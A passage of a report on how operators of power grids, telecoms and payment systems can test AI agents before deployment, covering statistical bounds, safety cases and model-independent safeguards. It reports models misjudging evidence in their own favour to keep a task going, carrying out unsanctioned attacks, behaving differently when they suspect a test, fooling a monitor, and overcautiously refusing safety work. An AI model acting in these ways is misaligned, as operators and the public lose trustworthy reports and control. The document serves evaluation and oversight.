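An operator can test whether an agent reports truthfully by making its tools fail. Suppose the agent should run a power-flow calculation on every plan. In some runs, the testers disconnect the power-flow software without telling the agent, then compare the agent's report with the software's log. Any report that the calculation succeeded in those runs is false. To pass, the agent should make no false claims about safety checks. An error rate of 1% might be tolerable for harmless slips, such as a start time that is a minute out.

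A model is harder to catch if it reports its actions correctly but misjudges the evidence in its own favour. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of bad argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used such arguments most. In 90% of its answers, it treated a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although plenty of real programmers use one. All the bad arguments they identified supported the conclusion that let the task continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training may reward it, but they lacked the information about training needed to settle the question.

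The same bias could be dangerous on a grid. Say an agent has nearly finished a switching plan when a reading suggests that line C is out of service. If the reading is right, the agent has to start again. An agent with this bias might dismiss the reading as a sensor fault.

Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual pieces of evidence from one incident, without the surrounding task. The fresh copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. A utility could likewise show a fresh copy of its model the reading from line C by itself, then check whether the agent reached the same conclusion halfway through its plan. The agent fails this test if its interpretation often changes in whichever direction lets it finish the job.

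Asking a model to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute for verification before deployment. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm after Anthropic's researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic first reported that its models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, and later regretted relying so heavily on the models' own statements. However, the company found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence in those incidents.

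System cards, developers' reports on a new model's behaviour and risks, had contained milder examples. Anthropic points to one in which Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. A utility should read these reports before buying a model, but shouldn't expect them to describe behaviour in a control room.

### Saying when it does not know

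This property has the best public measurements. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by an independent evaluation firm, covers factual questions in business, law, health, engineering and other fields. The firm's "hallucination rate" shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it can't give the correct answer:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

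The rates in autumn 2026 differed enormously:

| Model and effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the figure for Opus 5.5 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

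The 59% rate in the first row covers only the questions Astra failed to answer correctly, so it doesn't mean that 59% of Astra's answers are wrong. On those questions, Astra usually guessed. Overall, it answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2.

Another of the firm's scores makes it possible to estimate what this means in practice. The net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives nothing for declining. If *a* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly and *g* is its guessing rate, then:

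net score = *a* − *g* × (1 − *a*)

Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 out of 100 and Gemini 4 Carbon has 54. Solving for *a* gives these approximate results for every 1,000 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 585 | 45 | 370 |

Opus 5.5 gives 65 more correct answers than the other model, but it also gives 130 more wrong ones, nearly four times the other model's total. For an operator choosing between them, Opus 5.5 is better only if a correct answer helps at least twice as much as a wrong one harms. That may be true for a planner collecting ideas. But when a dispatcher needs a line's safe load, an answer of "I don't know" means a minute's search, while a wrong number could overload the line.

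These questions mostly test what a model remembers, but a utility would usually give the model the relevant documents. The utility therefore needs its own version of the test. It could write 500 questions about its network and, for half of them, withhold the document that contains the answer. A model could pass if it guesses on no more than 5% of the questions it cannot answer, and never about equipment limits or whether a line is live. It should also answer at least 95% of the other questions correctly, because otherwise a model that always declined to answer would pass.

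Of the four models above, only Gemini 4 Argon has a guessing rate below 5% on the public test. That result doesn't show which of the four would pass when given good documents. Buying Argon may not be simple, since Google was still limiting both Gemini models to selected users in late October.

Some gaps in a model's knowledge are harder to test with questions, because the model has to notice that conditions have changed. In their plans for NIST's guidance on infrastructure, Sheh and Stanley give the example of a monitoring system that checks for changes outside the range in which it was verified. To test a language model, testers could describe equipment that the utility installed last week, or a storm worse than any in its records, and see whether the model warns that its usual advice may not apply.

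### Stopping and handing back safely

Stopping at once isn't always safe. If an agent stops halfway through disconnecting a line for a crew to work on, the line may be disconnected but not yet earthed. If it stops after releasing 6,214 of 10,000 payments, staff need to know exactly which ones have gone. An agent that stops without reporting what it has done obeys the command but still leaves staff with a problem to sort out.

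Before the test, the operator should write down the safe state for each stage of the job. The testers then run the job in a simulator many times and interrupt it at every stage, including while a command is waiting for a reply. They check that the agent issues no further commands, except any the operator has approved for reaching the safe state. Then they give its handover note to someone who hasn't watched the job. The agent passes if, in every run, this person can use the note and the logs to finish or reverse the work correctly. Some runs should include a good reason to continue, such as being one step from the end, because an agent focused on its task might then ignore the command to stop.

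There is little published evidence on this, but two of the incidents that Anthropic investigated are relevant. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. In the other, an internal research model stopped attacking once it realised that its target was real, but when the researchers reran the situation, the model usually carried on. The first incident also suggests the simple precaution of giving the agent a working way to report that it can't finish, and testing whether the agent uses it.

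The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system and bring it to a halt in a safe state. It leaves the operator and the vendor to work out what counts as a safe state when a switching plan is half finished.

### Behaving in service as it did under test

All the other tests are much less useful if the model behaves differently once it is in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during the test. A language model could do the same without being programmed to, since it may work out from the details of a scenario that it is being tested.

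Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of this in newer models. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test. Anthropic's later models attacked far less but also suspected a test much more often, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

A model can also behave worse because it thinks the situation isn't real. GPT-6 Astra correctly concluded in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so its attacks might be weaker evidence of how it would treat real people. But models can also judge real work to be fake. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found signs in 0.76% of its internal traffic that a model thought it was in a simulation. If that rate applied to the roughly 700 outage requests that California's grid operator receives each day, an agent would mistake about five of them for an exercise.

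Small details can lead a model to treat a situation as a test. Mythos 5 sometimes took the year 2026 as evidence that its surroundings were fake, although Anthropic released it in June 2026. An operator should remove obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names and suspiciously round numbers, and check how the model reacts to real records that look odd.

The most useful comparison is between the agent's behavior in test scenarios and on live work. The utility can let the agent process real requests alongside its staff, without connecting it to any equipment, and compare its errors and skipped checks with those in the simulator. If the agent runs the power-flow calculation on 100% of test plans but 93% of live ones, it fails, even if none of the live plans was dangerous. A reasonable standard for passing is that the agent performs each safety check at least as often on live work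 as in tests, and that its rate of serious errors differs by no more than chance would explain. The result applies only to the version that the utility tested.

This comparison can't cover rare emergencies, because few or none will occur during the trial. Results from one simulated emergency may also be a poor guide to behavior in another. In UK AISI's exercises, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attempted an attack in at most 1% of runs. In Anthropic's own simulations, which used different scenarios and counted a wider range of actions, both models misbehaved about 30% of the time. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of the incidents, and says that building tests that show how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

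### Helping with legitimate emergency work

Little published research covers refusals in control rooms. The nearest evidence is from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, in which Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no sabotage of safety research, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5 often refused to work on it at all. Although both models are now old, the result shows how a cautious model can obstruct people trying to prevent harm.

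An operator can build a test from its own past emergencies. Experienced staff write down the requests they made, or would have liked to make, at the time. A dispatcher might have needed to know how to cut 300 megawatts from a city in ten minutes, and a bank's security team might have needed to know how a piece of malware moves money. The testers enter these requests in the blunt language people use under pressure, and they count late, watered-down and evasive answers as refusals.

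To pass, the model should refuse none of the test requests on which lives may depend. For other requests, a refusal rate of perhaps 1% is acceptable if staff have another way to get the answer. The test should also include requests the model ought to refuse, such as a disconnection request from an employee with no authority to make it, because otherwise the operator may end up with a model that also helps people it should refuse.

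The operator has to run this test with all the provider's safeguards switched on, because some refusals come from separate filters and not from the model. Anthropic found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. But a filter that reliably stops an intruder could also stop an engineer investigating the intrusion. A utility can ask the provider to exempt named staff, but should then repeat the test of authority, because the exemption removes a safeguard.

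### What an operator can see from outside

Operators can run some version of all seven tests without any special access. What they mostly can't find out is why a model passed:

| Property | What the operator can test | What the provider could add |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Whether the agent uses a forbidden power in a simulator | The model's full reasoning, which may show why it held back |
| Hidden instructions | Whether planted commands change its output | Attacks that have already worked on the same model |
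| Truthful reports | Whether reports match the logs | Studies of the model's internal activity |
| Admitting ignorance | How often it guesses about the operator's own network | Results for other settings and versions |
| Stopping | Whether it stops and hands back correctly in a simulator | Details of any part of the agent that runs on the provider's servers |
| Same behaviour in service | Whether trials match live work | Signs in the full reasoning that the model suspected a test |
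| Emergency work | How often it refuses realistic requests | Which filters caused the refusals, and exceptions to them |

A model's reasoning is the text it writes for itself before acting. Many providers show customers only a summary of it or nothing. Järviniemi and colleagues had the full text and consider it crucial to understanding the incident. Without it, they could not have distinguished GPT-5.5's zero from Opus 5.5's. But this text isn't a complete record of how a model reaches its decisions, and a biased argument in it can mislead its reader. Anthropic found that one of its automatic monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident the company investigated, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

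Studying a model's internal activity means measuring the numbers it computes as it works, which requires access to the model itself and specialist skills. A utility that runs an open-weight model has that access and could hire specialists, but it still wouldn't know how the developer trained the model. Even UK AISI, which worked closely with Anthropic and had much better access than any customer is likely to get, could only suggest a cause in the training process.

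### Who should verify

No law in the EU, Britain or the United States appears to require anyone to check this whole list. The AI Act comes closest, but even for high-risk systems it doesn't specifically require a test of whether an agent reports its actions truthfully or behaves the same in service as in testing. Most of the AI that utilities are buying probably isn't classed as high-risk.

Operators are best placed to test anything that depends on the job, because nobody else knows the local abbreviations, the safe state for each switching step or what dispatchers ask for in a storm. But a rural electricity cooperative can't build a realistic control-room simulator alone. Several utilities could share one, along with a bank of test scenarios. They should keep some scenarios secret, in case developers train their models on the published ones. Artificial Analysis checks for this by comparing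 scores on its public and private questions, and has found almost no difference so far.

Model providers have the most access to their models and the strongest reason to present the results well. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. OpenAI said it was correcting its figures to give its best estimate, and it also lowered the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. The correction may have been justified, but customers could not check either Astra figure. Artificial Analysis, which uses different questions and a different definition of hallucination, reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2, a later version of Astra. A utility comparing suppliers needs a single test that a third party runs on all their models.

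Outside evaluators could do this and also investigate what produced the results. Anthropic has given METR, an independent research organisation, access to records of its incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. This access is far more than any utility could negotiate, but it depends on Anthropic's consent and came after an incident rather than before a sale.

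Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading laboratories. Under his plan, governments could also block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

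Safety advocates had the opposite complaint about a bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that they considered it weaker than the main bill already there. One weakness was that evaluators would need no licence. A developer that can choose and pay any evaluator has a reason to choose a lenient one, and the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. Company auditors face the same temptation, which is partly why governments license them.

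The case against licensing evaluators is that their field is small and its methods are unsettled. A licence that prescribed today's tests might exclude the people developing better ones, or leave too few evaluators to meet demand. A licence could avoid both problems by covering evaluators' conduct rather than their technique. It could set rules on who pays evaluators, what else they sell to the developer, how they protect secrets and whether they must publish unfavourable findings. Developers could still argue about the right way to test for hidden instructions, but they couldn't pick an evaluator because it would give them a favourable result.

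A government can also test models itself. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found that it carried out more unsanctioned attacks than two earlier OpenAI models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Customers need this kind of warning, but UK AISI published it on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch. The institute also has no power to block a release. Energy and telecoms regulators do have power over operators, but few employ people who could run such a test.

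The testing can therefore be divided according to what each party has access to. Licensed evaluators with the same full access as the provider should test each major model for the properties that are hardest to judge from outside, especially truthful reporting and consistent behaviour in service, and publish the results before operators have to choose a model. Operators should test the finished product in their own setting. The sector regulator could help most by requiring both sets of results before an agent gets any authority over the service. Until it does, an operator can ask for the evaluators' results in its tender and treat a provider's refusal as a reason to give the model a smaller role.

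## How much testing supports a claim of safety

A pass mark such as "no unauthorised actions" means little until the operator decides how many runs the agent must complete. An agent that oversteps its authority in one run out of ten has a 12% chance of completing twenty runs without doing so. The operator therefore has to choose the highest failure rate it can accept, then work out how many runs would rule out a higher one.

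### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that an agent fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, so that one result tells you nothing about the next, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the value of p at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives:

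p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, testers who see no failures in n independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 paper, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?", which *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites in its framework for AI in safety-critical work. A bound of 1% takes 300 trials without a failure, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one trial fails, the 1 in 10,000 bound takes about 47,000 trials. California's grid operator handles roughly 700 outage requests a day, so it would need 43 days to collect 30,000 trials. An agent that failed once in every 10,000 requests would still make about 26 mistakes a year there.

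For some properties, the operator can tolerate occasional failures and needs to measure their rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the number of trials as (z ÷ d)² × p, where p is the observed failure rate, d is the acceptable margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a refusal rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes roughly 9,600 requests.

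The choice of formula can greatly change how many trials are needed. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI with Hoeffding's inequality, a bound the paper acknowledges is notoriously conservative. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with this inequality takes about 150 million trials without a failure, 5,000 times as many as with the rule of three. A regulator that adopted it could reject systems that were safe enough.

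Repeated attempts make it more likely that an agent will pass by chance. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 30,000 trials without a failure. If a vendor submits 20 versions with that failure rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The operator should therefore ask how many versions the vendor tried.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (November 2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop testing. The method calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next case will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, and updates that limit as results come in. Testing can end once the limit drops below a threshold, and the statistical guarantee holds whenever that happens. This suits language models, which can fail in many different ways. But the limit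 covers only new kinds of failure, so the operator still has to fix or contain the known ones.

### Integrity levels and the 342-year test

Functional safety engineers already have targets for how rarely a protective system may fail. The main international standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels. For functions that equipment needs no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the levels limit the chance of failure each time. For functions in frequent or continuous use, they limit dangerous failures per hour. The rule of three shows how much clean testing each limit would take:

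| Level | Limit for rarely used functions | Clean demands needed | Limit for continuous functions | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million hours | 342 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,420 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million hours | 34,200 years |

The figure for level 2 comes from dividing 3 million hours by the 8,760 hours in a year. No manufacturer waits that long, so engineers mostly justify a level with failure data for each component, backup channels and strict methods for writing the software. Those methods allow little use of AI, since the 2010 edition of the standard recommends against using it to correct faults at level 2 and above.

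Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined the limits of testing in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), focusing on software such as flight controls, where the target is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They showed that without other strong evidence, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure.

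Nobody has refuted that arithmetic, but the testing can be done faster. A thousand identical systems running at the same time would accumulate 3 million hours in about four months, though those hours would support a safety claim only if the systems together encountered the full range of conditions.

Researchers, including Littlewood and Strigini, have also worked out how to combine tests with earlier evidence that a program contains no faults, such as a mathematical proof. Suppose engineers start out 90% sure that a program is perfect, and assume that otherwise it fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 trials. About 7,500 clean trials would then make them 95% sure that it is perfect, a quarter of the number the rule of three requires. This could work for a short program that trips a breaker, but not for a language model, because nobody could justify starting out 90% sure that the model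 never makes a mistake.

### Why language models strain the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, test cases resemble real use and the system stays the same. All three assumptions are hard to meet with language models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that statistical safety arguments are sensitive to assumptions like these.

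Suppose testers write 300 scenarios and run each one 100 times. The 30,000 results are not independent, because a model that handles a scenario correctly once will probably do so again. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of results by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between the results of those runs. If r is 0.5, the 30,000 runs are equivalent to about 594 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.01% to 0.5%. Some repeats are necessary because a language model's answers vary, but after the first few, a new scenario adds far more information than another repeat.

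The tests also have to include enough cases from the conditions in which failure does the most harm, such as storms. If storms account for 1% of a utility's work, 30,000 cases from its records include about 300 from storms. If the agent passes all 300, that shows only that it fails in less than 1% of storm cases, which is weak assurance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) notes that any claim based on tests depends on the test inputs being similar enough to those in use. The utility can simulate thousands more storms, but its claim then depends on how realistic the simulator is.

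The model provider may also replace the model before the utility finishes a 43-day test. Strictly, the count then goes back to zero. A small update probably leaves some of the earlier evidence valid, but there is no generally accepted way to calculate how much.

More trials don't help at all if the model recognises that it is being tested, because every trial then has the same bias.

### What tests of grid agents have measured

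Published tests of grid agents are far smaller than these calculations require, and most measure capability rather than reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes average benchmark accuracy, which shows what a system can do, from reliability, which is how dependably it works over a stated period and under stated conditions.

The test closest to emergency work in a control room comes from the tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, July 2026). An agent using GPT-4o faced 13 scenarios on each of three standard test networks, which had 14, 30 and 57 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect). Most scenarios involved a fault such as a lost line, an overload or a voltage outside its limits. The agent could try a correction, rerun the power-flow calculation and try again, for up to 50 rounds.

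It removed every violation in 17 of the 39 scenarios. It succeeded in 8 of 13 on the smallest network but only 3 of 13 on the largest, which is discouraging because real grids can have thousands of buses. With one attempt and no simulator, GPT-4o fixed only 3 of the 39. The researchers ran this repair test only with GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

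They did use newer models for a simpler task, calculating the flows on a network. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave almost exact answers when they could call conventional power-flow software. Without it, their figures for each line on a 118-bus network were wrong by an average of 54 to 99 megawatts. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) had earlier reported that six models succeeded every time on a 118-bus network, also with conventional software doing the calculations. But models can also choose the wrong tool. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026), an unrelated project, found that DeepSeek-V3 picked the right one in 84% of 50 scenarios about connecting new equipment to the grid.

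The newest models in these tests did very well on a narrow task. In *AgentiGrid* (Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues, November 2026), four models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, simulated faults on a 10,000-bus network. They issued the right commands and reached the right verdicts in all 120 sessions. But in two sessions GLM-5.3 took a correct voltage from one bus and reported it for another, so it put the drop caused by a new load at 2.6% of normal voltage instead of 15.9%. Software that only checks whether each number appears in the log would miss this mistake.

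Models do worse when they have to decide what to look for. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find the 20 most dangerous pairs of line outages among 1,035, while simulating no more than 80. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 on average. A simple rule that started with the most heavily loaded lines found 52%, which is a good reason to try conventional methods first. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models 300 questions about synthetic equipment records. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 74% across three kinds of task but only 49% on questions that compared several devices.

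Few researchers repeat their tests enough to show how much results vary. Etingov and Biswas (2026), in *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, describe their work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory as a proof of concept and did not repeat runs systematically. Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues (2026), in *RestoreBench*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with three kinds of agent each, on 92 cases in which the power-flow calculation had failed. They ran each combination once, partly because the runs cost $978 in model fees. That is about 50 cents a run, so 30,000 runs would cost around $15,000. A utility could afford that but would find it harder to write thousands of distinct, realistic scenarios.

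Testing also needs correct answers to mark results against. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested three agents on 41 kinds of engineering problem. In one case, all three named the same faulty section of line and were marked wrong, but their answer was correct. The scoring program's checks had missed the program's error because the reference solution used the same faulty code.

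Some agents have achieved perfect scores. Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a badly tuned model of a solar plant, and it fixed the settings in all ten runs. The exact version of the rule of three shows how little such scores rule out:

| Perfect score | Highest failure rate it is consistent with, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 repairs by Opus 4.8 (Zhang and colleagues) | 26% |
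| 30 of 30 sessions with correct commands, for each model (Tsybina and colleagues) | 10% |
| 41 of 41 new problems solved by the best agent (Trashchenkov) | 7% |

Even these bounds are generous, because they treat repeated runs of the same task as independent. None of these tests included GPT-6.2 Astra or the Gemini 4 models, which may well score higher. But a perfect score on 41 problems would give them the same 7% bound.

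### Telecoms and payments

Telecoms has a similar benchmark, *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026), for which 15 senior engineers wrote 234 tasks based on real maintenance cases. Agents attempt the tasks by sending commands to recorded versions of real equipment. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, reconstructed the path of network traffic correctly in 88% of tasks but found the full cause of a fault in only 48%. In the fault tasks, it ran only about half of the checks the engineers had specified. That measure is somewhat harsh because it gives no credit for reaching the evidence by another route. Still, a carrier would want to see the evidence before it let an agent restart a gateway that carries emergency calls. *TelcoAgent-Bench* (2026) also tests whether agents can resolve network problems, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly consisted of questions about telecoms.

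Payment systems usually provide enough trials, since a large card network handles 30,000 transactions within seconds, but it is hard to find out which decisions were wrong. Reports of fraud can take weeks to arrive, and a customer whose legitimate payment is declined may use another card and never complain. A bank can better estimate how often its model declines legitimate payments by letting through a random sample of those it would have declined and counting how many were legitimate. The bank loses money to fraud on that sample, so it has to keep the sample small and exclude the riskiest payments, which leaves it knowing least about the refusals in which the model was most confident.

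### Building a safety case

No realistic amount of testing alone can prove a language model safe, so the operator has to combine test results with other evidence. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

Take the agent that drafts switching plans. The utility's main claim might be that using it to draft plans a day ahead causes no more injuries or outages than drafting them by hand. A short outline could look like this:

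| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can only draft plans | Its account has no permission to operate switches, and testers failed to send a command from it | Someone later widens its access for convenience |
| It rarely drafts a dangerous plan | No dangerous plans in 3,000 varied cases, which suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000 | The cases are too alike or leave out storms |
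| Other safeguards catch dangerous plans | Conventional software calculates the load on every line, and crews test and earth lines before touching them | The agent and the software use the same out-of-date outage list |
| The evidence applies to the version in use | The utility records the model version and repeats the tests after a change | The vendor changes the model without telling anyone |

Each type of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. Limiting the agent's role removes some accidents entirely, and with independent safeguards the agent doesn't have to meet the whole safety target by itself. The last column is the most useful because reviewers can use it to see where to look for problems. For example, the outage list could defeat two safeguards that appear to be separate.

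The main claim compares the agent with current practice because people make mistakes too, and no utility tests a dispatcher 30,000 times. If records showed that engineers draft one dangerous plan in every 500, then 1,500 clean trials would be enough to show that the agent does so less often. But equal error rates don't mean equal risk, because a flaw in the model affects every plan it drafts, possibly at several utilities, while an engineer's bad habit affects only that engineer's plans.

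A safety case can also make weak evidence look conclusive. In an example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score is 0.18 and the limit is 0.25. If that score were a failure rate based on 9 failures in 50 tests, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.29, above the limit. The safety case should therefore compare the upper bound, not the estimate, with the limit.

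The bigger danger is that people write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe and missed the hazards that led to the fire. A utility can reduce this risk by having someone outside the project look for flaws in the safety case, with enough authority to stop the deployment.

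### Functional-safety standards for AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, is the main international document on AI in safety functions. It classifies an AI system partly by how closely it is tied to a safety function. The AI might make safety decisions automatically, support the safety function (by diagnosing faults, for example), help engineers develop it, or sit outside it but still affect it. An AI that replaces the temperature relay on a transformer makes safety decisions. The switching-plan agent sits outside the safety function as long as relays and the crews' own checks provide the protection.

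The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure Class I with existing functional-safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is enough for Class III. A large language model performing a safety function would probably fall into Class III, because nobody can fully specify its behaviour or trace how it reaches each answer. This supports the cybersecurity agencies' advice to keep language models out of safety decisions.

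ISO and IEC have been developing TS 22440, a more detailed successor to TR 5469, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025, so an operator should check which parts are available before naming it in a tender. TR 5469 is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements, so a vendor that advertises "compliance" with it is promising very little.

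## Safeguards and fallbacks that do not depend on the model

If no realistic amount of testing can show that a language model is safe, the operator needs safeguards, independent of the model, that stop a bad output from doing harm, and a fallback that keeps the service running without the AI.

### Building on a part that nobody can verify

Engineers have long built safe systems around parts they can't fully trust. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, remove or change any item, and a short check then determines whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too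 long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is correct however many errors the fast program contains.

A control-room command is harder to check, because often nobody can say what the right command would be. But it may still be possible to calculate whether a command would leave the system in a safe state. In a design called Simplex, a monitor makes that calculation and rejects any command that would make the system unsafe, and a simple backup controller can take over. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex, but the aircraft is supposed to stay within the conditions that a second, simpler controller can handle. That controller uses methods from the Boeing 747 that have been in service for more than 25 years. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an even simpler backup, in a system that stops aircraft from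 hitting the ground. The backup performs one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) applies Simplex to foundation models in vehicles and drones. It separates a model's capability from its authority, so the model can propose anything but can act only while the monitor's safety conditions hold. The backup doesn't have to match the model's abilities, and a drone's backup might only make it hover. Infrastructure needs a more capable backup that keeps at least the most important service running, because a phone network that stops has failed.

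The approach also depends on a simple check, such as using power-flow software to test whether a switching plan would overload a line. No short program can confirm that an agent has found the true cause of a fault, so for that kind of work the operator has to rely more on people and the fallback.

### Relays, limits, holds and reversals

A protective relay measures the current on a power line and opens a circuit breaker if the current stays too high for too long, whatever the cause. If an agent's bad plan puts 260 megawatts on a line that can carry 200, the relay disconnects the line before it is damaged, but the town may then lose power. To protect the town's supply as well, the utility needs its power-flow software to block any command that would overload a line. Many modern relays are small computers with settings that engineers can change remotely, so the agent's account must not have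 permission to change those settings.

Hard limits restrict which commands the equipment will accept. A battery's controller could reject any command to supply more than 20 megawatts or to change its output by more than 5 megawatts a minute. The controller has to enforce these limits because the agent may not follow them if they are only written into its instructions. The limits should also cover the combined effect of many commands. An agent that may switch off only one phone mast at a time could still switch off every mast in a valley, one after another. A better rule would be to reject any command that would leave an area with fewer than two working masts, whichever agent or person sends it.

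A missing overload limit contributed to one of Canada's largest telecoms outages. In July 2022, staff at the carrier Rogers deleted a filter while tidying some routers' settings. Routing data flooded the network's core routers, which crashed within minutes, and more than 12 million customers lost service. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) found that an overload limit on the core routers could have prevented the failure. The outage did not involve an AI agent, but such a limit would work equally well against an AI agent's mistake.

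Payment systems can combine spending limits with holds on payments. If an AI shopping agent may spend up to €500 at a time, a fault that makes it buy the same thing 100 times could cost the customer €50,000. A daily limit of €1,000 would stop it after two €500 purchases. A bank could also hold every large payment to a new recipient for an hour, whatever its fraud model recommends.

The fraud model also needs an upper limit on the share of payments it declines. If it normally declines 2% of card payments and suddenly declines 10%, the payment system could switch to older, fixed rules and alert staff. A real wave of fraud would trigger the same switch, so the bank might also lower the maximum payment until someone has investigated.

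Some routers can also reverse a change automatically. An engineer can apply new settings provisionally, and the router restores the old ones if no confirmation arrives in time. The default time limit is ten minutes, according to Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*. The extract in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013) shows that the internet standard for this feature makes the reversal mandatory.

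The timer offers no protection if the agent that made a change also confirms it. A carrier could instead require a successful test call to the emergency number from an ordinary phone. With equipment that supported automatic reversal, such a test might have cut the 2025 Optus outage from 14 hours to minutes, although emergency calls during those minutes would still have failed. Reversal is less useful for payments because the money may already be gone, so banks have to rely more on holds.

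### The beta-factor calculation

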